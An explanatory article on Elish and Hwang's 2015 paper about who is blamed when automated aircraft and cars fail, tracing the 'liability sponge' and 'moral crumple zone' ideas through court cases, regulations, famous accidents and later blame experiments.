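# Elish and Hwang's "Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!" and accountability for automated systems

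## What did Elish and Hwang argue in 2015?

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, is a working paper about who is held responsible for accidents in automated aircraft and cars. Most of it is about aviation. Elish and Hwang argued that over roughly a century, autopilots took over more and more of the work of flying and newspapers gave the machines much of the credit for making it safe, while pilots and airlines were still held responsible for crashes. They expected drivers of automated cars to end up in the same position as pilots, and they wanted the law to change before that happened.

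Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York, posted the paper on 24 February 2015, and Elish and Hwang revised it on 18 May. It was the first in a series of comparative studies of "intelligent systems" from the institute's Intelligence and Autonomy Initiative, which ran from 2014 to 2018, according to Data & Society's *Intelligence and Autonomy*. The MacArthur Foundation funded the work. Elish was a cultural anthropologist working towards a doctorate at Columbia University and was due to finish it in 2017, according to XPRIZE's *Madeleine Clare Elish*. Hwang was a 2014–2015 fellow at Data & Society, and a later Data & Society biography lists him as a partner in a law firm and technology consultancy.

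### The worry about driverless cars

Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Don't Require a Bunch of New Laws* (2014) described the worry of the time about who is to blame when one person's car hits another's and neither person is driving. Some reporters thought the question could stop the technology from succeeding. Villasenor (2014), a professor of engineering and public policy at UCLA, collected their headlines, including one about whether lawsuits would kill the autonomous car.

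Elish and Hwang define automation as a device or system that does all or part of a task that a human did or could do, a definition they borrowed from researchers who study how people work with machines. The researchers describe degrees of automation on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it makes every decision without human input. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system while it is in use, such as a pilot or a driver.

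Product liability is the law on when makers and sellers must pay for harm caused by their products. A claim can be based on negligence, which is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care. In an example from Villasenor's longer paper, the Brookings Institution's *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, a company that tested its automatic brakes only on dry roads would be negligent if they then failed in the rain. A claim can also be based on strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. In another of Villasenor's examples, a maker accidentally ships one car with prototype braking software, and a flaw in that software causes a crash. The maker can owe damages however careful it was, but the injured person must still show that the product had a defect. That requirement is important to what Elish and Hwang went on to propose.

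Villasenor concluded that existing law could handle driverless cars, with a few narrow exceptions. Elish and Hwang, who recommended his review to readers, agreed that no legal crisis was coming but saw this much less favorably.

### From the autopilot to the driver's seat

Elish and Hwang begin their argument with how autopilots work. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot, first flown successfully in 1913, used a gyroscope to sense the aircraft's position and an electric motor to move the cables that worked its control surfaces. It controlled two of the aircraft's three axes, while modern autopilots control all three. Since the 1970s, the autopilot has generally been part of a larger system that also automates navigation and communication.

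As machines did more of the flying, newspapers and manufacturers credited them with making flight safe. Elish and Hwang found that legal responsibility mostly did not shift to the people who designed the equipment. Courts, federal regulators and accident investigators continued to focus on the pilot and, through the pilot, on the airline. Elish and Hwang saw the same pattern on a small scale in cars. In 1969 a New Jersey court told a speeding driver that he was still "driving" when the cruise control was on.

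Elish and Hwang argued that driverless cars would probably cause no legal upheaval. Courts would fit them into existing law as they had fitted autopilots. Liability would fall on whoever was supervising the car, even while its sellers advertised a vehicle that drove itself, which they thought unfair. They called an operator in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the liability for actions that were spread across a whole system. Hwang put it more bluntly to Chalabi in *A Guide to Infrastructures* in 2018, saying that the human functions as a scapegoat for what went wrong with the technology.

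Elish and Hwang accepted that highly automated aircraft had made air travel much safer, and they expected automation to make driving safer too. They did not object to automation itself, and Elish (2019) said so explicitly in a note in *Moral Crumple Zones*, where she later developed the argument.

### The praise, from 1914 to 1986

Early flying was so dangerous that any device for steadying an aeroplane was newsworthy. As late as 1938, an American judge called aviation "ultra-hazardous" because even a well-built and well-flown aeroplane might crash onto people below.

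On 1 July 1914, the *New York Times* announced that an inventor had found the "long-sought aeroplane stabilizer". In November 1916, it reported a device that made airships "foolproof". In June 1946, a *Chicago Daily Tribune* reporter described an autopilot that almost eliminated the "human element", leaving the pilot only to monitor the equipment from takeoff until the aeroplane came to rest.

The example from 1947 is the flight of an American military transport, a Douglas C-54, from Newfoundland to England that September. It flew under automatic control, following a programme on punched cards. *Time* magazine called the system "the Brain" and reported that most of the crew, with little to do, played cards and read books. This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* names fourteen people on board, including a navigator and an assistant navigator. According to a dispatch in the newspaper archive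 Papers Past, the flight's commander told reporters that those on board could have slept but were too interested in watching the equipment. Captain Thomas Wells, the copilot, thought automatic flight was still in its "Model 'T' stage".

The last example, about the Airbus A320, comes from the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* of 9 October 1986. (The text of the 2015 paper misdates the article to 2009, though its footnote has the right year.) The A320 was a fly-by-wire airliner, meaning that the pilot's controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. An aviation expert told the newspaper that the system would protect the aeroplane and everyone in it from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

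Elish and Hwang chose these examples without counting articles or explaining how they picked the ones they quoted, and five reports across 72 years are too few to show what coverage was usually like. Similar praise appears outside their selection. The Spectator (1914) reported Orville Wright's promise that his own stabiliser would make aeroplanes "absolutely fool-proof". The Nelson Evening Mail's *New Aeroplane Device* (1922) reported a US Army announcement of an automatic control more dependable than a human pilot. In February 1946 the Associated Press described a transport plane whose crew only monitored the equipment, in a dispatch archived on Papers Past as *No Hand Need Touch Controls*.

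But some press coverage was scornful. According to Military Times' *Lawrence Sperry*, when Sperry won 50,000 francs in a Paris competition in June 1914, the *New York Times* put the news on page 6, and on 22 June its editorial page belittled the invention. Nine days later, the same newspaper ran the headline that Elish and Hwang quote. Around 1933, Time's *Practiced Robot* described a Sperry autopilot that slammed the controls and jerked a passenger plane around the sky.

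Some of the praise also came from people with a stake in the device, such as Wright and the Army. But Elish and Hwang report that after the Second World War, airlines also built their marketing on the pilot's skill and responsibility, dressed crews in military-style uniforms and gave them nautical ranks. The airlines were selling the public both a trustworthy captain and a clever machine, which makes it less surprising that the captain took the blame.

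The paper has evidence about what newspapers praise and whom courts hold liable, but almost none about whom ordinary people blame. These are three separate matters, though the paper's title suggests a single pattern.

### Why the pilot?

Elish and Hwang offered two explanations. The first is that airlines and manufacturers have more power than a flight crew, and a finding of "pilot error" is convenient for everyone except the pilot. They took this point from Steven Leveen's 1982 dissertation on cockpit automation. The second is that people tend to overrate the abilities of machines and underrate those of humans, a pattern they wrote that historians of technology have found in many periods.

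Elish and Hwang did not try to decide whether the pattern of praising machines and punishing humans exists because people misjudge machines or because powerful companies benefit from blaming the operator. They said they were less concerned with why the pattern exists than with the fact that it exists and still has influence. That is a fair limit for a short history, but it leaves a gap in the case for their policy proposals, because the right remedy depends on the cause. If people misjudge machines, better information might help. If companies benefit from blaming the operator, information alone will probably not do much, and a rule that makes those companies pay looks more useful. Elish and Hwang proposed measures of both kinds.

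### Strict liability for a car that works

A pilot has extensive training and specialised knowledge of the aircraft, whereas the buyer of a driverless car would have only an ordinary licence and the claims made in advertisements. Elish and Hwang rejected the argument that anyone who chooses to ride in such a car accepts the risk, because the buyer has no good way of judging that risk. The maker can judge it, because it has the performance data and the expertise to interpret them. It can also change the design at the lowest cost, before the car reaches the market.

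The gap they saw in the law concerned cars that function properly. When a defect causes a crash, the maker may already be strictly liable. But a complicated system can do exactly what its designers intended and still surprise the person in the driver's seat. On the authors' reading there is then no defect, and liability stays with the operator. They proposed treating such a case as if the car had been defective. The maker would be strictly liable unless it had complied with rules that reduced the buyer's disadvantage in information. Three principles were to guide those rules:

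1. Makers must disclose "agency chains". The authors never formally define the phrase, but they seem to mean an account of who or what decides at each step, whether software or a person. A maker that failed to disclose the system's decision-making to the operator would be liable.
2. The chains must be legible to the user, so that a driver can make a sensible decision about when to intervene. Makers would also have to provide adequate guidance and controls for the moment when the system fails.
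3. The law must recognise that each level of automation demands its own skills. States could create a special tier of training for self-driving vehicles, and courts could take a driver's extra certification into account when dividing the risk.

A car may be designed to return control to the driver on short notice. If the driver does not react to this handoff in time and the car crashes, the driver is responsible under existing law, according to Elish and Hwang. Under their rule, the maker would be responsible unless it had made clear how the car decides to give up control and had equipped the driver to take over.

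Villasenor had analysed almost the same case differently for the Brookings Institution a year earlier. He expected the injured person to argue that the short warning was itself a design defect. A court would then often ask whether an alternative design could have reduced the danger without spoiling the product or adding needless cost. "It worked as designed" is therefore a weaker defence than Elish and Hwang suggested, since the design can be the defect. Their proposal would still be a big change, because the injured person would no longer have to show that a better design was possible. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law have guided many state courts, had tied claims about design and warnings to foreseeable risks, which brought them closer to negligence.

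The exemption for makers who disclose enough is harder to assess, because the paper sets no standard for "enough". Carmakers already issued warnings. Mercedes-Benz, for example, told owners of its automatic braking system to pay attention to traffic at all times. If a notice like that satisfied the rules, the driver would be liable again, with more information but no more control over the car. The second principle guards against this by requiring usable controls as well as information, but a legislature would have had to work out what that meant in practice.

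Elish and Hwang also argued that makers would gain from the change, because people may not buy automated cars unless they trust the rules around them. Their model was aviation, where the industry itself had lobbied for federal safety regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 brought in pilot licences and aircraft certification, and began to give flying a reputation for reliability. They also feared that a few well-publicised crashes would otherwise push lawmakers into more extreme measures, and that a patchwork of state rules and court rulings would leave makers unable to estimate what they might owe. These are reasonable guesses from history, but the paper has no evidence about how car buyers or carmakers would respond.

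### Why not blame the machine?

Another option was to make the car itself legally liable. Elish and Hwang discussed this in *When your self-driving car crashes*, a popular version of their argument published in Quartz in July 2015. They took the idea seriously. American law already treats corporations as persons, and a machine with legal personhood could carry insurance, which might get money to victims quickly. But they objected that designers could use it to evade responsibility for choices that contributed to the accident.

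Elish and Hwang had already rejected the idea in their working paper on more basic grounds. They wrote that society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice, and that a computer program is an extension of the engineers and designers who made it. They wanted legal responsibility to extend beyond the operator to that wider network of people.

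## Did courts, regulators and investigators keep pilots responsible?

Elish and Hwang cited lawsuits, federal regulations and accident reports as evidence for their claim about pilots. The regulations and reports fit the claim fairly well, but the lawsuits fit it less well, and the paper gets important details of several of them wrong.

### The lawsuits

Lawsuits over autopilots first appeared in the 1950s, when autopilots became standard equipment and commercial flying became common. Elish and Hwang drew on *Considerations in Autopilot Litigation* (1983), an article by the aviation law specialists Cooling and Herbers, and consulted both men in 2015.

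One of the cases began on 13 March 1961, on an American Airlines flight from Los Angeles. As the plane was levelling off near 27,000 feet, the crew switched on the part of the autopilot that holds a set altitude. The nose dropped, throwing a passenger, Marion Nelson, about the cabin. The copilot disconnected the autopilot immediately. Mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's components after a problem on a flight the day before. Nelson and her husband sued the airline and lost at trial, but an appeal court reversed the decision.

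The California Court of Appeal's *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc* (1968) is a negligence ruling, although Elish and Hwang present it as a case of strict liability. The court applied the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, under which the nature of an accident can justify an inference that the defendant was careless. The airline could have rebutted the inference by proving an innocent cause, or care so thorough that the accident must have been unpreventable. It had good evidence about the flight engineer's checks and the crew's flying, but it called none of the mechanics as witnesses. The Nelsons argued for strict liability on appeal, but the court refused to consider the argument because they had not raised it at trial.

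Proof of care could help the airline under the inference of negligence, but would not have helped it under strict liability. In the California Court of Appeal's *Roberts v. Trans World Airlines* (1964), a jury had found that TWA's evidence overcame the inference. *Nelson* also fits the paper's title poorly. The court accepted that the evidence supported the crew's handling of the aircraft. Suspicion fell on the maintenance work, and a company stood to pay.

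In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aeroplane crashed after flying into the turbulence behind a large jet. The claimant blamed government air traffic controllers, but by Elish and Hwang's account, the court blamed the pilot for not engaging an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. They describe a similar ruling from 1981 about a pilot who flew into cloud without using his autopilot and went into a spiral. The pilot's side lost both cases, but no autopilot had failed, so the pilots were not taking the blame for a faulty machine. The rulings do show how confidence in automation can add to a pilot's duties, because once courts regard the autopilot as the safer choice, a pilot can be negligent for flying by hand.

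*Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1962) came from a crash in December 1959, when an Allegheny Airlines plane hit a mountain near Williamsport, Pennsylvania. Only one passenger survived. The families of the pilot and three other crew members sued Bendix, which Elish and Hwang describe as the maker of an autopilot that the crew had accidentally switched off. In the judgment, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the device is a compass. The families argued that someone had pressed an unguarded button while the plane was banking, which would have reset the compass's gyroscope at the wrong angle and given the crew false headings. The button was made not by Bendix but by an unknown builder, perhaps using drawings in a Bendix manual.

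The judge ruled for Bendix without a full trial. He assumed for the sake of argument that designing the button without a guard was careless, but held that the later carelessness of the builder and of whoever pressed the button relieved Bendix of responsibility. The manual's warnings about accidental operation helped Bendix. The judge added that the design did include a guard of a sort, meaning a lamp that stayed lit for five to fifteen seconds after someone pressed the button. Elish and Hwang quote this remark as though it were about the manual.

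*Goldsmith* is a problem for Elish and Hwang's proposed exemption for makers that disclose enough. Bendix had disclosed the hazard to its customers, and the dead crew's families got nothing. A button that is easy to press by accident might fail the proposal's test of adequate controls, but a rule that rested mainly on disclosure could lead to the same result. The ruling is also old, and the judge noted a growing tendency to hold designers liable for leaving out safety devices, even where the danger was obvious.

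Elish and Hwang cite *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.* as a case that a manufacturer lost. They write that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturer over an autopilot that malfunctioned when it should have disengaged, but they give no citation for the ruling. In a reported case of the same name, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina in 1972, an insurer alleged that a defective air duct or hose had caused a 1969 crash. The Fourth Circuit, not the Tenth, affirmed that decision in 1973. Elish and Hwang may have put the wrong name to a real autopilot case, but as it stands the example is weak evidence.

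Autopilot manufacturers seem to win most of the time. Cooling and Herbers told Elish and Hwang that claims against them very rarely succeed. AVweb's *Manufacturer Wins in Lawsuit Stemming from 1999 Crash* describes one such win, which took an eight-week trial and about 30 expert witnesses. A lawyer for the autopilot maker S-Tec argued that the failed instrument was not part of its system. He also argued that nobody was using the autopilot at the time, because radar data showed a turn that would have needed a pilot's input.

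That trial shows how much can depend on reconstructing what the equipment was doing. A crash usually destroys most of the evidence, and electronic malfunctions are harder to trace than mechanical ones. Elish and Hwang thought a claimant with physical evidence would probably win against a manufacturer. If so, manufacturers may escape liability largely because faults are hard to prove, whatever judges and juries think of machines.

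Published rulings also leave out settlements, so they cannot show how much autopilot makers have paid. According to Elish and Hwang, makers such as Honeywell settle only rarely and without admitting fault. The rulings don't show that pilots themselves paid, either. Early autopilot suits typically named the airline as the defendant, so the party punished was often a corporation rather than a pilot. In *Goldsmith*, the pilot's family was among those suing.

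### What the regulations require

Under the federal rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. Elish and Hwang wrote that courts have consistently treated this rule as settling liability, but they acknowledged exceptions where a claimant can prove that a manufacturer was negligent or sold a defective product. The exceptions matter because the rule covers who commands an aircraft and lets the pilot depart from other flight rules in an emergency, but does not specify who must compensate an injured passenger.

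Another rule, 14 CFR 23.1329, required autopilots in small aeroplanes to be designed so that a pilot could disengage them quickly or overpower them by hand. In 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued guidance that took pilots' reaction times into account. If the autopilot malfunctioned during climb, cruise or descent, the aeroplane had to stay safe even if the pilot took three seconds to act after recognising the problem. During manoeuvres and on approach to landing, the guidance allowed one second.

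Elish and Hwang call these times an amendment to the regulation, but the document they cite is an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply. In 2017 the FAA replaced its detailed design rules for small aeroplanes, including this regulation, with broader performance standards. A separate part of the code covers airliners.

The allowances require the designer to build a system that tolerates a slow human. But they also assume that a pilot who has been watching a machine can diagnose a fault and take over within seconds. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported the figures, and they noted that Cooling and Herbers had found none in 1983 either. In an FAA study, *Automation in General Aviation* (1997), Beringer and Harris tested pilots' reactions to eight malfunctions, some obvious and some subtle, and examined whether an audible warning made a difference. Their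 work came too late to be the original basis for the figures.

### How "pilot error" became the usual cause

In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. The Bureau of Air Commerce, which then regulated flying, gave the probable cause as pilot error, because the pilot had not tried to switch to the right fuel tank. Its report listed as contributing errors that supervisors had put the aeroplane into service without working out how much fuel it used, and that the fuel gauge had not worked properly. Elish and Hwang use the case to show how an official finding can single out the pilot even when investigators know that other people's failures led to his mistake.

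They also cite a 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. They say the board attributed most accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990 to pilot or crew error. The board acknowledged that such accidents "typically involved other human, mechanical and environmental factors".

The statistic is weaker evidence of unfairness than it may seem. Flying became steadily safer over those years as automation increased. If better equipment prevents many mechanical accidents, crew errors will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if pilots make no more mistakes than before and investigators treat them fairly. The study was also a review of accidents that involved the flight crew, as its title says, so it is more useful for understanding crew errors than for measuring how common they are. The Electra report supports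 Elish and Hwang better because it shows investigators ranking the causes of a single crash.

An investigator's "probable cause" also differs from a legal finding of liability. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and American law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. In the S-Tec case, the jury never saw the NTSB's report. The NTSB can therefore name a pilot as the cause of a crash for which a manufacturer has to pay. The finding can still harm the pilot's reputation, because newspapers report it as the explanation.

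### The handoff

Automation requires pilots to watch a reliable system for hours and then take over within seconds when it fails, which people do badly. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry discussed the problem of switching between passive monitoring and active control in a 1980 NASA report, which Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still recommends. They questioned the assumption that automation could eliminate human error. Later research that Elish and Hwang cite found that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases. Flying skills also fade without practice.

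Pilots can take much longer to respond than the three seconds in the FAA's guidance. In 2014 the crew of an AirAsia Airbus A320 pulled a circuit breaker after repeated warnings from a faulty rudder system. This disconnected the autopilot and the automatic protection against stalling, apparently to the crew's surprise. The plane rolled into a steep bank, and about nine seconds passed before either pilot tried to take control, according to Air Facts Journal. The plane then stalled and fell into the sea. Pulling the breaker was prohibited, so a fair account has to include both the pilots' mistake and a design that left them unprepared for its effects.

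Some safety researchers have called the sudden handoff a design flaw. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) reports that Eric Geiselman, the lead author of two articles on the subject, compared it to a pilot who throws up his hands and shouts "Your Plane!" at the copilot. He and his co-authors wanted the autopilot to get the pilot's acknowledgement before it disengaged. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, they thought that existing, affordable technology could do this and that more pilot training was not enough. The crash of Air France Flight 447 was one of the crashes that prompted their proposal.

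### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude.

One pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped while the plane was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose were a mistake. The plane hit the water about four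 minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

News reports concentrated on the crew. Elish and Hwang point to a CNN story that began with the pilots' failure to react and mentioned only in its second half that the tubes had a known icing problem that nobody had yet fixed. Elish later argued that certification encouraged this focus. Regulators had approved the automated system, including the way it returned control to the crew when it lost reliable data. It was working as approved when it did this on Flight 447, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could count as having failed.

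The argument works well for the autopilot's disconnection and the stall warning, which followed their design, but not for the pitot tubes, which had malfunctioned. The pilots also made a serious mistake, since the plane could have kept flying if they had held its attitude and engine power steady. The French investigators' final report covered the crew's actions, their training and the confusing signals in the cockpit, so it was broader than much of the news coverage.

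French prosecutors could not charge the dead pilots, and the defendants in the criminal case were Air France and Airbus. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that Airbus had handled the pitot tubes negligently and that Air France had informed its pilots about them carelessly, but it found no certain causal link between those faults and the crash. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they then appealed. At a second trial in the autumn of 2025 they asked for convictions, and the appeal court set its judgment for May 2026.

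French courts do sometimes convict an airline. In September 2026, a Paris court found Swiftair guilty of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Swiftair owned the aircraft, which was flying for Air Algérie. The conviction is a public judgment against a company, although the fine of 225,000 euros is tiny for an accident on that scale.

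### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes after Elish and Hwang published their paper offer a further test. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically if it detected a risk of stalling. In each case, a single faulty sensor activated MCAS. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

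The pilots tried to override the system, but it re-engaged after a short delay and lowered the nose again, according to Plane & Pilot's *Automation In Aircraft Can Kill, When It’s Not Saving Your Life*. Pulling back on the control column would have interrupted this kind of movement on earlier 737s, but it did not with MCAS.

Boeing's safety case again depended on an assumed reaction time, about four seconds for a crew to recognise and counter an unwanted activation. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. As Plane & Pilot explains, designers have to estimate how long a properly trained pilot will need to respond before a fault of this type becomes unrecoverable. If the estimate is too short, the aircraft can pass its safety assessment with a hazard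 that real crews cannot handle.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. Some of the early response still followed the pattern Elish and Hwang described. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the crews had not completely followed procedures. Some American politicians questioned the training of foreign pilots. But the evidence about MCAS also drew attention to Boeing and the FAA, which had certified the aircraft.

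Boeing then paid far more than any company in the older autopilot cases. In January 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. Later that year it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in the families' lawsuits and agreed not to blame anyone else, including the pilots. The government later found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. In 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Boeing avoided a trial through a new agreement in 2025, worth about $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

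The outcome counts against the claim that the law always leaves responsibility with the operator. But the case against the MAX's manufacturer was unusually strong, because two similar crashes happened within five months, flight recorders preserved the evidence, and internal messages showed what Boeing employees had known. Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, whom they accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

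## How did the argument become the moral crumple zone, and do experiments support it?

In their July 2015 Quartz article, Elish and Hwang called the operator who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone" as well as a "liability sponge". Elish later developed the idea of the moral crumple zone on her own. She presented it at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, on 1 April 2016, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, although her later acknowledgments date the talk to 2015. She posted a preprint two days after the talk and published the finished article in 2019.

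A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish applied the term to a person who had limited control over an automated system but bears most of the responsibility when it fails. The metaphor reverses the roles, since the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. The earlier term, "liability sponge," describes only where the liability ends up, while "moral crumple zone" also describes who benefits.

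To show that an operator is a moral crumple zone, an experiment must find that people blame the operator more than the operator's control justifies, and that they judge the technology more favorably as a result. Finding that people blame the operator is not enough, because the operator may deserve all the blame.

Elish also changed the subject, writing in 2019 that her article was about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The 2015 working paper had relied on lawsuits and regulations, and the abstract for the 2016 talk still listed legal liability and automated warfare as topics. In the 2019 article, Elish left out warfare and used a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage as evidence. She still thought that public blame could affect the law, partly because people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

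Elish's account of motives softened too. In Quartz, she and Hwang warned about designs that keep a "human in the loop", in which a person must approve or supervise what the machine does. Tesla, for example, planned to have drivers approve a lane change by pressing the indicator. Elish and Hwang thought designers had an incentive to give drivers just enough control for courts to blame them every time. In 2019 Elish wrote that a system's structure and media coverage might inadvertently take advantage of operators. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require proof of what designers intended.

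Elish also applied the idea to people other than operators. Google reported in 2015 that human drivers had caused all the accidents involving its test cars, and 10 of the 12 were rear-end collisions. Elish and Hwang suggested that the cars might have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case those drivers were moral crumple zones too. This was speculation, and it doesn't fit well with a definition based on the nearest operator.

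### Three Mile Island and the Therac-25

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the operators relied on other readings, which were misleading. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end.

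Elish argued that the operators had become the plant's moral crumple zone. Managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. She accepted that the operators made the accident worse but objected that the coverage treated their mistakes in isolation.

Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

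Elish used the contrast to work out when a moral crumple zone is likely to form:

1. The accident has just happened and is getting a lot of publicity. News of the Therac-25 came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.
2. The operator appears able to do something about the failure. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong, but lacked the information or authority to correct it.
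3. The system works as designed, and the design itself is the problem. The Therac-25 plainly did not do what its makers intended.

The third condition is doubtful because a valve jammed at Three Mile Island and the speed sensors iced up on Air France 447, her other main case. The Therac-25 also differs from those accidents in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which differences matter.

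Elish answered the objection that "moral crumple zone" is only a new name for a scapegoat by arguing that the blame comes from how the system is built. Her point about the certification of Air France 447's autopilot illustrates this, since nobody had to plan for the pilots to take the blame. Her reply is convincing for the aircraft but less so for Three Mile Island, where her evidence is mostly what news stories emphasized. Ordinary scapegoating could have produced the same coverage.

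### When the driver and the car both fail

Unlike accident histories, experiments can keep the accident the same and change only who was in control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) did this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using 786 American participants in September 2017. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the key scenario, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on scales of 0 to 100, and the researchers pooled the two ratings.

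Human drivers scored about 17 points higher for blame than machines. Machines averaged 68 when both drivers were machines, but a machine main driver with a human backup scored only 57.2. The machine had made the same mistake in both stories, and having a human there reduced its blame. This is close to a direct measurement of the protection in Elish's metaphor, although it does not show whether people would then trust the car or its maker more.

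When both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. But in another story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup far more, whether it was a human or a machine.

The gap between human and machine also shrank in later versions. It was about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points, in the same direction, in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would let carmakers off too lightly and thought federal rules might be needed, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for those concerns.

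The experiment also doesn't settle whether the human deserved the extra blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to settling this by asking what the driver could have done. They recruited 250 people and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every story, a car had been driving itself for a long time, suddenly prompted the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to do so. Some participants read about a driver who had been paying attention, while others read about one who was looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

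Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware, by about 31 points on a 100-point scale, and that less aware drivers were less able to take control. But they rated distracted drivers about 10 points *more* responsible than attentive ones. On average, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's. They did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when the driver was less able to react.

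Blaming the driver who was reading the news is reasonable, because that driver chose to look away. The driver whose mind wandered is a better test of the moral crumple zone, because drivers' attention drifts during long supervision, as pilots' does. Participants blamed this driver about as much as the one reading the news. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known that it could fail. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, assigned the driver less responsibility. The researchers had not told participants about these limits, and most participants had never or only rarely driven such a car. Better information might therefore change the result, but the researchers did not test that.

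### When there is only one driver to judge

Other research seems to contradict this. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In their first study, 198 participants each read six stories about crashes. Some participants read only about human drivers, and others only about machine drivers. A second study with 317 people gave the same overall result, though the difference was small.

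The results are compatible because the participants had different choices. Franklin and colleagues gave them one driver to judge, so a machine had no human to share the blame with. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car. Their figures from a second study show the effect. A fully automated car scored 75.6, but a machine with a human backup scored 59.5 for a comparable failure. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), a set of experiments on how people judge owners and their property, suggests this happens because people who see harm look for someone to blame and may seize on the only candidate.

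So people can be harsher on machines in general and still go easier on a machine that has a human supervisor. Elish's concept requires only the second. But Franklin and colleagues' findings count against one explanation Elish and Hwang gave in 2015, that people tend to overrate machines. Participants in Franklin's study thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake, and blamed it more anyway. The researchers suggested that people may hold machines to a higher standard.

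### AI colleagues and AI agents

More recent experiments have looked at office work instead of cars. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member team at a bank that had made a serious error with loan applications, without indicating which member was at fault. Across four studies, participants assigned the human about 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system rather than a person.

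This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first study, with 302 people, they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. This gives some support to Elish's worry that people may accept fault so readily that they don't use their rights, although participants still gave themselves slightly less than half the points. The difference arose partly because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, so the result needs repeating.

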